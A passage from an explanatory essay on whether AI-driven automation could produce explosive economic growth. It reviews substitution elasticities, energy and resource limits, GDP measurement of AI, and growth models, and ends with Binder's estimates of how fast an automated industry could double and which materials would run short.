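| 2 | 91-fold | 0.5% | nearly 10-fold |

Physical goods become more expensive in every row. When substitution is easy, their price rises more slowly than income, so they take a smaller share of spending. When it is difficult, their price rises much faster than income.

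These are averages, and a household left out of the growth could do very badly. At an elasticity of 0.5, if its real income stayed the same, it could spend its whole income on physical goods and still get only about 7 per cent of the amount it had before.

The starting share of spending on physical goods also matters a great deal. If it were half, the hundredfold increase in information goods would only double consumption at an elasticity of 0.5 but multiply it by 30 at an elasticity of 2.

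No one has measured this elasticity in an economy with so much information and so few extra goods. Most estimates for energy and other inputs are well below one. They measure a different kind of substitution, but they are still a reason to take the first row seriously.

The example leaves out information that improves physical goods. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the supply of information goods once more would raise the 17-fold gain only to 18-fold. If better designs let each house, machine and meal provide twice the service from the same materials, consumption would grow 29-fold. In an economy short of physical goods, AI would therefore add more value by improving those goods than by producing more information goods.

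### Murphy's argument about cheap energy

Murphy (2022) argues in *Limits to economic growth* that economic growth has to end soon after growth in energy use does. He and his main critics agree that energy use on Earth must level off eventually. Murphy supposes that half of the economy depends on physical resources when this happens, and that the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold per century. If the physical part stays the same size, its share of the economy falls to 5 per cent after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, which Murphy finds ludicrous because everyone needs them and nobody can produce more of them.

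Murphy had made the same case in 2012 in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, which reconstructs a dinner conversation with an unnamed economics professor. He argues that energy's share of GDP must have a floor, because if energy became cheap enough, one person could buy all of it, and other people would then offer more. The professor suggests a floor of 1 per cent, compared with roughly 10 per cent today. Murphy concludes that growth would stop when the share reached that floor, after the economy had grown tenfold. At 30 per cent growth a year, that would take about nine years.

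Noah Smith, an economist with a physics degree, replied on the blog Noahpinion that air is also finite and vital, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone who tried would drive up the price and probably lose money. The comparison is imperfect because there is far more air than people can breathe, while Murphy's energy supply is fully used. But Smith is right that the price of one more unit doesn't show how much the whole supply would cost to buy.

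The economist Robin Hanson found a more basic mistake, in Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits*. Energy can keep a fixed share of spending while the value of consumption grows without limit. Hanson used the Cobb-Douglas formula, which with Murphy's share of 10 per cent is

value = energy^0.1 × other goods^0.9

If energy stays fixed and other goods grow a hundredfold, value grows 63-fold. People still spend 10 per cent of their income on energy, so its price rises in line with their incomes. They have a hundred times as many other goods, although Murphy calls such a price rise inflation without real growth.

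Hanson's formula lets people survive on almost no energy, but the result doesn't depend on this. Suppose people need 80 per cent of the energy supply to stay alive, and only the remaining 20 per cent counts in the formula. Energy's share of spending is still constant, and value can still grow without limit. A good can therefore be vital without limiting the rest of the economy, as long as there is enough of it for everyone.

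Murphy's conclusion could still be right for a different reason. If information goods are a poor substitute for physical ones, growth does hit a ceiling, but physical goods become expensive as the economy approaches it. If physical goods start with half of spending and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original economy. Murphy's chart happens to level off at the same point, because he caps the non-physical part of the economy at 75 per cent, a figure he calls arbitrary. Physical goods end up with a quarter of spending in his version, but with nearly all of it when the elasticity is 0.5.

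In the 2011 post, Murphy also argued that if food fell to 1 per cent of the economy, farmers would become much poorer than everyone else. This would happen only if the number of farmers stayed the same. If machines let 1 per cent of the workforce feed everyone, that 1 per cent of income could pay them an average wage.

He admitted in the same post that the end of economic growth is a less direct result of physics than the end of growth in energy use. In the dinner conversation, he argued that virtual experiences could not replace physical goods for everyone, because some people will always want real flowers and rain. Both economists replied that average living standards would keep rising even if those people gained nothing.

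### How long value could keep rising

After the dinner, Murphy accepted that life could go on improving with a fixed energy supply. He called this "development" instead of growth, and doubted that it could continue at 2 per cent a year. Noah Smith thought Murphy had conceded the whole argument, since economists count such improvements as growth. The disagreement about how fast such growth can continue remains, and Hanson is closer to Murphy on it.

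Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns from better designs. He imagines a civilisation that has spent a million years improving its virtual worlds and still improves them by 4 per cent a year, or a billionfold every 529 years. If value rose that fast, a person should be willing to trade the current design for a one in two billion chance of the design from 529 years later, and otherwise get one half as good as the current design. Few people would take that bet. Hanson concludes that humans don't care enough about subtle differences for the value of their experiences to keep growing exponentially.

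Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point about the whole economy on his blog, Cold Takes. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years would multiply today's output by 3 × 10^70, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. At 30 per cent a year, the same increase would take about 620 years. Some readers objected that creativity could add value without adding matter. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky agreed that this was possible in theory, since people might discover an experience they valued 10^71 times as much as everything the world now produces in a year. But he saw no good reason to expect it, and thought that a civilisation able to create such experiences would probably approach their maximum value quickly.

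These arguments are about human minds and are less certain than the Carnot limit, but they are still good reasons to doubt that value per joule can grow exponentially for thousands of years. They don't show that it is near its maximum now, so it could still grow a great deal in the next few decades.

### What GDP would record

GDP counts what people pay for, so a free program adds nothing to it directly. One way to value such a program is by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that Americans got about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. Four of the main suppliers recorded about $7 billion of American revenue from these products.

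For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, researchers asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across all users, the 2026 average comes to $172 billion a year. But the median in 2026 was only $11.40, so most of the total comes from a minority of users who gave very high figures.

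When people do pay, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens and then replaces its model with a better one at the same price. If statisticians treat the new model as a separate product, they record no change in price. If they judge it twice as good, they record half the price and double the real output.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the change in posted prices of text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. Prices fell by about 7 per cent a year when each model's own price was tracked, and by about 40 per cent a year when prices were adjusted for quality using benchmark scores. Other versions of the quality-adjusted calculation gave falls of 29 to 59 per cent a year. The American consumer price index uses the first method for software.

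The size of the adjustment is uncertain. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, where models might have seen the questions in training, the ranking of the models barely changed, but most of the estimated price fall disappeared under two of the three statistical treatments. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which is far harder to measure than which is better. Zhu also found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, as opposed to a token.

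In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 per cent. If prices had fallen at Zhu's 40 per cent a year, the same growth in spending would imply output growth of about 300 per cent, and a 7 per cent fall would imply about 160 per cent. Zhu's prices don't cover the same activities or exactly the same years, so this comparison shows only how much the result depends on the quality adjustment.

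Korinek and McKelvey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), estimate that the American AI economy was about $250 billion in 2025 and growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year after quality adjustment. Another year of such growth would add $6.5 trillion of output at 2025 prices, more than a fifth of American GDP. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2025 prices, so the figure greatly overstates the benefit to users.

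The same problem arises in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Measured at the starting prices, the economy grows 95-fold, because information goods increase a hundredfold and have a weight of 95 per cent. Measured at the final prices, it grows only 1.2-fold, because information goods have become so cheap that the increase adds little. Real consumption grows 17-fold. Statisticians can get close to this figure by updating the prices every year and multiplying the yearly growth factors, a method called chaining.

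Chaining works well in the example because people's tastes stay the same and spending patterns change smoothly. In general, as *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) explains, the result depends on the path prices and quantities take. A chained index can show growth even if the economy ends up where it began.

New products are another difficulty, because they have no price from the previous year for comparison. Many improvements also happen inside organisations that never sell them. Brookings notes that statisticians often value a firm's own AI systems by what they cost to build, so if a system becomes twice as useful at the same recorded cost, the gain does not appear in the statistics. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that the new international standard for national accounts treats AI as a distinct asset, but that AI remains difficult to value.

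*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers whether AI could transform the economy while measured GDP growth stayed below 30 per cent a year, and judges that measurement errors that large are unlikely. This is reasonable if AI and robots produce many more houses, cars and machines, because statisticians can count those. It is less convincing if growth consists mostly of better software, because the choice of price index alone could then move measured growth above or below 30 per cent.

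## Growth models in which AI automates production and research

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to more than 30 per cent a year, a gap far too wide to be explained by how statisticians measure output. Forecasters mostly disagree about how much work machines will take over, how soon, and how much the remaining human work will slow the rest. They argue less about natural resources because many of their models leave them out.

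### The range of forecasts

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The modest scenario is only slightly above an estimate the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2025. The middle one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

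Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look further ahead and expect tasks that machines can't yet do to hold back the whole economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their figures and traces most of the disagreement to these "weak links". Bayesian Investor (2026), who expects automation to come earlier, replies in *weak links and limits to economic growth*.

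The highest forecasts assume AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both define explosive growth as about 30 per cent a year and treat it as a serious possibility.

| Forecast or scenario | Assumption about automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Small effects on cognitive work | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 |
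| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Larger effects on cognitive work | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | GDP 32% higher in 2030, growing 15% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, as Coey reports them | Gradual, with strong weak links | Output about 4% higher by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | Moore's law spreads to everything | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |
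| Bayesian Investor | Earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti consider | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | AI replaces nearly all human labour | Growth of 30% a year or more possible |

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, co-wrote both the paper with 15 per cent growth in 2030 and the paper with a 4 per cent gain by 2040. The results come from similar models with different inputs.

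### What is left when machines replace labour

Capital now earns about a third of income, so doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about a quarter. Adding machines alone therefore can't keep growth going. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines would double output, and people could use part of that output to build more machines. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) shows that growth would then continue without any new inventions. If inventions also made the machines better, the growth rate would keep rising.

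The remaining fixed input is natural resources. Trammell and Korinek add them with a Cobb-Douglas function, which for a resource share of 5 per cent is

output = technology × machines^0.95 × resources^0.05

If people invest a constant share of output, machines eventually grow at the same rate as output. With a fixed supply of resources, the growth rates then satisfy

growth of output = growth of technology + 0.95 × growth of output

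so output grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output eventually grows by 20 per cent a year. Before automation, with a capital share of a third, the same improvement gives only 1.5 per cent. If technology doesn't improve at all, growth eventually fades to zero, because each extra machine has a smaller share of the resources to work with.

But "eventually" can mean centuries. The table uses the same formula and assumes people invest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. In the first column, a machine yields a third of its cost in output each year, roughly what capital yields now. In the other two columns, it yields twice its cost each year.

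| Years after full automation | Yield ⅓ of cost, technology +1% a year | Yield twice cost, technology +1% a year | Yield twice cost, no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% growth | 44% growth | 43% growth |
| 50 | 8% | 29% | 18% |
| 100 | 11% | 24% | 11% |
| 200 | 17% | 21% | 6% |
| In the long run | 20% | 20% | 0% |

For the first century, growth depends much more on how quickly machines can produce enough to cover the cost of replacing them than on the resource share. Economists can estimate that speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

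The last column also shows how weak a limit this formula imposes. Output would rise by a factor of 10^19 on the same land, ore and sunlight before growth stopped, so the model can't be used to find where the physical limits are.

### When resources are hard to replace

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy where resources are hard to replace. Once machines are plentiful, its output can grow only as fast as resource-augmenting progress. Progress of 1 per cent a year, which gave 20 per cent growth in the Cobb-Douglas case, gives only 1 per cent growth in this one, even if machines do all the work.

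They chose Cobb-Douglas as a middle course between ignoring resources and letting them stop growth. They think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future because natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, and that share isn't noticeably rising. They also note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground, and that rare-earth metals are widespread in ordinary rock and can be extracted with enough energy.

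These are good reasons at ordinary growth rates. If energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 3 per cent a year would take about 290 years to use up a 5,000-fold margin, but growth of 20 per cent would take only 47. The low resource share is also less reassuring than it looks. Trammell and Korinek infer from estimates of substitution that the share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to get more from each unit of resources. To keep it low in an economy growing by 20 per cent a year, resource supply and resource productivity together would also have to grow by about 20 per cent a year, which is far faster than anything in the historical record.

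### What automating research adds

So far the rate of invention has been a given. Many growth economists explain it with a formula in which more research speeds up invention, but each advance makes the next one harder to find:

growth of technology ∝ research effort^λ ÷ technology^β

In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort raises the level of technology by λ/β per cent. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about a third.

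Automating research alone would then have a small lasting effect. Better technology raises output, which allows more research machines to be built, and these improve technology again. Each round of improvement is a third as large as the one before, so the total is 1 + ⅓ + ⅑ + … = 1.5 times the first round. With a population growing by 1 per cent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.33.

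The temporary effect could be much bigger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The chips' combined computing power had been doubling every ten months. At that pace, research effort could rise a hundredfold in under six years, which would eventually raise the level of technology about 4.6-fold.

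Automating production as well makes the feedback far stronger, because more output now means more machines in every industry. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ/β > share of income going to inputs that people can't produce more of

Today that share is mostly labour's, about two thirds, so a ratio of a third is too low. After full automation, only natural resources' share of 5 per cent is left, so a third is more than enough. Output in the formula would then become infinite at a finite date. That is physically impossible, so the model must fail before then.

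The same condition gives a rough idea of where the acceleration might end. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and no resource-augmenting progress, the resource share passes a third by the time output has risen about sevenfold, and growth would slow from there. A sevenfold rise is still as much as the world economy would grow in 66 years at 3 per cent a year, which fits Trammell and Korinek's view that a long acceleration would come before the slowdown. Automated research could also extend the acceleration by finding ways to use resources better.

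All of this is sensitive to the estimate of a third. Trammell and Korinek cite figures of about 0.6 after adjusting for researchers' falling average ability, above 1 for AI software and about 5 for computer chips. However, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and some knowledge comes only from running real factories. Korinek, Jones and colleagues found that faster research added well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three of their scenarios, because physical tasks slowed it down. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback.

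### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described in 2019 an economy in which production requires many different tasks and none can easily stand in for another. Machines can do some of them and people must do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and an unlimited supply of machines,

maximum output = output without automation ÷ (share of tasks left to people)²

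| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No maximum |

If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, close to the usual rate in rich countries. If they take over 10 per cent of them each year, output grows by about 23 per cent a year. Growth forecasts from this model therefore depend largely on how fast automation is expected to proceed.

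Jones and Tonetti used a model of this kind to account for past American growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave at Princeton, attributes around half of that growth to automation. They found that machines' productivity at a given task had risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

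Gains in tasks that are already cheap add little to output. If software accounts for 2 per cent of spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an infinite supply of software raises output by only about 2 per cent, unless it also takes over tasks that people do now. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output. For example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI systems now choose and carry out some research steps themselves, so this example may soon be out of date, but physical weak links may last longer.

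Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which can stay the same size without limiting growth elsewhere. If AI can do all work given enough computing power, firms eventually automate every bottleneck, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Automating science raises growth further. With Bloom and colleagues' ratio of a third, output would grow by about 40 per cent a year if computing power grew by 30 per cent. Growth stays finite because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given.

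This last assumption ignores the physical limits on computing. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10^21 calculations a second and might reach 10^54 in the long run. At the energy-efficiency limit that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill calculated for ordinary computing, 10^54 calculations a second would take the power of nearly 100 million Suns. All the sunlight that the Earth intercepts would support about 5 × 10^36. Computing on Earth could therefore still grow enormously, but not without bound.

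Restrepo does suggest reading "computing power" as a bundle of computing and energy when machines do physical work, and lists energy production among the bottlenecks. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that scarce inputs such as rare-earth minerals could still limit growth. For Restrepo's result to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. This is Georgescu-Roegen's objection applied to AI, which can do a miner's job but can't replace the ore.

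*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends the model to physical tasks that are very costly or impossible to automate. Moravec's paradox is that walking and handling objects are harder for machines than mathematics. If a physical task that can't be automated has a share of one half, the workforce is constant and workers' productivity doesn't improve, output grows half as fast as computing power.

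Bara's numerical example, in which physical work takes 92 years to automate, is unreliable. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 calculations a second but enters it in the example as 10^22 a year. With the correct unit, automation takes about six years. The example also assumes only half a million workers. With three billion workers and the correct unit, automation takes about 50 years.

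### Energy in the models

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* models production with only two inputs, labour and a single kind of capital that includes both data centres and lorries. It leaves out natural resources and energy. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

The omission hardly matters for a gain of 1.6 per cent. It matters more for an economy growing by 15 per cent a year, because firms can't quickly cut much of the energy they use per unit of output, and new power lines take years to build. The extreme scenario would need growth that uses little energy or a very rapid expansion of supply. Korinek and colleagues make capital more expensive as demand for it rises, which may capture some of this pressure, but their results give no figures for electricity or copper.

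Naudé calls this habit "energy blindness" and finds it throughout the theory of innovation and growth, including models that ignore the energy needed to run the AI. The complaint is largely fair. Naudé also fitted a curve to world data for 1990 to 2024 and found that a 10 per cent rise in GDP per head went with about 9 per cent more energy use. If that relation held, output growth of 20 per cent a year would raise energy use by nearly 18 per cent annually. But the curve can't show whether energy caused the growth, and it covers a period when much of the world was building its first motorways and power grids.

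One of Naudé's criticisms rests on the mistaken claim that Aghion, Jones and Jones assume AI can easily replace human researchers' tasks. Naudé infers this from a negative parameter in their formula, but a negative value means an elasticity of substitution below one. They therefore assume that substitution is difficult, which creates the bottlenecks in their model.

Lemoine has built a growth model that does include energy, and finds that its source matters. An economy that runs on wood and crops needs steady technical progress just to keep a growing population from getting poorer, because land is fixed. Coal removes that drag, since people can open more mines. Solar panels differ from both because factories make them, and the factories can run on solar power. In a simplified version where energy is the main input to making panels,

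growth of energy supply = yearly yield × share reinvested − yearly wear

The yearly yield is the energy that new panels produce each year for every unit of energy used to make them. If the yield is 0.5, and people use a fifth of all energy to make new panels and lose 4 per cent of panels a year, the energy supply grows by 6 per cent a year. With a yield of 0.15, the supply shrinks by 1 per cent a year.

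Lemoine shows that robots could keep such growth going without technical progress if panels and robots are productive enough. The robots build panels and more robots, and the panels power the robots. This is the only model discussed here in which an automated economy has to produce the energy it runs on.

Yet Lemoine's robots work only in the energy and robot industries. People still make everything else, which limits how much cheap energy raises living standards. With an energy share of 5 per cent and a labour share of 60 per cent, output per person grows only one-thirteenth as fast as energy per person. Energy growth of 20 per cent a year would therefore raise living standards by about 1.5 per cent a year. If robots did the rest of the work too, output could grow as fast as energy.

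Lemoine also treats sites for panels as unlimited, which is reasonable for a while but can't remain true if the energy supply keeps growing exponentially. The December 2025 version has no finished numerical estimates, so it shows that a threshold exists but not which side of it a real solar industry would be on.

### Hammond's case against explosive growth

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not to 30 per cent a year for long. His objections have little to do with resources. He argues that Davidson's results and those of Erdil and Besiroglu depend on a "knife edge". Accumulation alone keeps output growing only if doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually stops.

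This is correct about the very long run but has little bearing on the next fifty years. In the example with an exponent of 0.95 and no new technology, growth was still 18 per cent after half a century. Hammond also points out that research gets harder, and that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu had already allowed for this. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate, they found that growth accelerates whenever the exponent on machines and AI workers is above about 0.68. This is the condition from Trammell and Korinek's model in another form.

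Hammond's points about demand are harder to answer with a formula. A pizzeria may get more productive as it grows, but its customers will eventually tire of pizza, and an idea for making better pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. So increasing returns within one firm don't imply increasing returns for the whole economy. Also, only people consume, and they have only 24 hours in a day. Owners could spend their income on more machines, and the investment would count toward GDP, but eventually the machines have to make something people want.

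Hammond also doubts that today's laws and institutions could survive an economy that doubled every two or three years. China has grown by about 10 per cent a year, but it was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology. These are strong reasons to doubt that explosive growth would last for decades, but weaker reasons to doubt a burst of a few years, especially one spent building power stations and factories.

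### Evidence for an economy that doesn't exist yet

No economy has been fully automated, so economists have to estimate the parameters of these models from economies where people do most of the work. The models can show what follows from a given resource share, elasticity or return to research, and which of these matter most. A model that leaves out resources can't show how much they limit growth.

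The nearest precedent is the long history of human population growth. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that for most of the past million years, population grew about as fast as food production allowed. More people had more ideas, which raised production and allowed more people. People in his account play the same role as self-copying machines in the AI models, and land is the fixed input. Trammell and Korinek note that growth did speed up over this period, as the model predicts. But the acceleration took many thousands of years, and people need far less copper than robots do.

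Recent data don't yet show a break from past trends. William Nordhaus proposed several tests in 2021, including whether growth was rising and whether information technology was taking a rapidly growing share of investment. Trammell and Korinek report that the results were still negative in 2025. They add that if AI automates research first, the usual economic statistics may give almost no warning of such a break.

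Stiglitz's test, whether resources take a growing share of income, would work here too. If the elasticity is 0.5 and resource productivity doesn't improve, tripling machines and labour would raise the share from 5 to about 14 per cent. Economists could detect this rise from prices and incomes long before output neared its ceiling, although a war or an oil embargo can also raise the share for a few years.

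## Calculated limits on the expansion of an automated industry

In the growth models, a fully automated economy grows as fast as its machines can make more machines, a speed that economists have to assume. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated it from American industrial statistics in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He found that physical output could double about every 14 months with today's production methods. How large such an industry could become is a separate question that depends on ores, sunlight and how much heat the Earth can get rid of.

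The idea of an industrial explosion is slightly older. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, who might then produce about ten times as much. Robots later replace the workers and build more robot factories. In the last stage, atomic-scale machines do the building. Binder's figure of 14 months is for the second stage, with no inventions beyond AI and robots that can do people's jobs.

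### How fast machines can copy themselves

Suppose a factory can make new equipment worth 70 per cent of its own value each year, after paying for materials and power, while 10 per cent of its equipment wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 60 per cent a year. A whole economy is harder to calculate because its industries depend on one another: steelworks need machine tools, and toolmakers need steel. Binder used input-output tables for 398 American industries in 2017, with data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. For every good, he required that

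output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount in use as equipment

The highest growth rate that all 398 industries can sustain together is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. The calculation assumes that people consume nothing, and heavy industry dominates the resulting economy. Machinery makes up 17 per cent of output instead of today's 1 per cent, and construction almost 20 per cent instead of 5.

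Binder then replaced the workers with robots and computers. A robot body has much the same parts as a car, and he assumed mass production would cut its cost to $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it saves about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

The table adds Binder's assumptions one at a time. Factories run day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance.

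| Assumption added | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 120% | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 101% | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to arrive and buildings 6 | 80% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

Even the last row exceeds the 30 per cent a year that defines explosive growth. If factories kept today's working hours, the 14 months would lengthen to about 18. Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar results.

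Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that the first doubling would take about a year. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, which implies a doubling time of two years, or less if the factories run continuously. But Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting this approach, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

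The result is more sensitive to the cost of robots and computing than Binder suggests. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that a tenfold increase in this cost would not significantly affect growth. In his tables, however, it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, before any delays. Growth would still be very fast, but significantly slower.

An automated industry could also double in less than 14 months, because manufacturers chose today's methods when labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder left out the offices and services that only human workers need, allowed cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and let industries return to older methods. A steelworks of 1947 employed more people per tonne than a modern one but used less machinery, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. His central estimate is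 a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less certain, partly because it compares goods made seventy years apart.

Construction delays then become the main obstacle. In Binder's simplest model of them,

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

where the rates are continuous, so 0.8 a year means doubling in about ten months. If machines became ten times better at copying themselves, the doubling time without delays would fall from ten months to one. With a two-year delay, it would fall only from 22 months to eight.

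### Costlier mining and the end of oil

Fast growth would push miners into poorer ores and deeper wells. To see how much this matters, Binder raised the amount of equipment that each kind of mining is assumed to need. A tenfold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc reduced growth only from 120 to 116 per cent a year, because mining these metals uses a tiny share of all equipment. The same increase for oil and gas reduced growth to 51 per cent.

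Oil is also the first major resource to run out. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that increasing it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. If the economy doubled every 14 months, it would reach five times today's size in less than three years. Natural gas could support an economy perhaps eight to ten times today's, and coal an even larger one, but the carbon dioxide from burning them would do enormous damage to the climate.

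An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Using costs projected for 2030, Binder calculates growth of 65 per cent a year on nuclear power and 57 per cent on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, both before construction delays. Four hours of storage would not last the night, so the solar figure is optimistic. The 14-month figure accounts for the switch only by doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel, which leaves growth at 101 per cent before delays. It therefore describes a brief period of growth on fossil fuels better than what could follow. For an electrified economy, Binder gives a doubling time closer to two years than one.

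### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries, while keeping consumption at or above its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production doubled within months. Electricity grew most slowly, because the industry is already large and needs a great deal of equipment to expand.

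If people reinvest half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. The first doubling is growth of about 17 per cent a year. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, since most are still in use and many are houses.

These times start at full automation, when the AI and robots already work. The calculations also assume that investors respond at once and that regulators don't hold up construction. Binder expects slow adoption and regulation to delay the expansion rather than prevent it, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed than its rivals. The tables provide no evidence for this political forecast.

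### Why energy payback time limits growth

An economy that runs on solar power has to use some of its energy to build more panels. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if people used all of the energy to make panels, and everything else were free, the number of panels could not grow faster than

highest growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

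Because new panels start helping to build others straight away, the shortest possible doubling time is about 70 per cent of the payback time, or seven days in this example.

Binder uses the input-output tables to calculate a payback time of about 1.6 years for a power industry built from today's large solar farms. Energy production alone would then need at least 13 months to double. The figure for today's power stations is only about a month, because they burn fuel that nature has already made.

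The 1.6-year figure corresponds to a yearly yield of about 0.64, a number that Lemoine's model of robots and solar panels lacked. In an economy that reinvests a fifth of its energy and loses 4 per cent of its panels a year, the energy supply grows if the yield is above 0.2, so present-day solar technology is well above the threshold for self-sustaining growth.

Binder also designed a hypothetical solar system that uses as little material as possible. Most of a modern panel's weight is there to help it survive for decades outdoors, which is wasteful if the energy supply doubles every few months. His panel is a plastic film that lasts one year, weighs 100 grams per square metre and unrolls over the ground. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules, and it delivers an average of 40 watts, so it repays its energy in

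4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

Batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the payback time to about ten days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories gives a shortest doubling time of 13 days, or 16 with delays. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the shortest doubling time would be about a month.

Nobody has built this system. Solar cells of the type Binder chose, which use perovskite to absorb light, have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but no factory makes them on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Binder also relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how heavy the factories would be and how long they would take to build.

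Even if the design worked, the whole economy would not double in two weeks. In Binder's tables for an economy without offices or construction delays, making all energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then become the slowest things to reproduce. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because they need much longer supply chains.

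### The materials that run short first

The table shows roughly how much power Binder's solar system could supply before it used up known reserves of each element. Reserves are deposits that companies can mine profitably today.

| Element | Power supplied when reserves run out | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 terawatts | 3 |
| Iodine | 70 terawatts | 3.5 |
| Tin | 480 terawatts | 24 |
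| Nickel | 540 terawatts | 27 |
| Copper | 1,100 terawatts | 55 |

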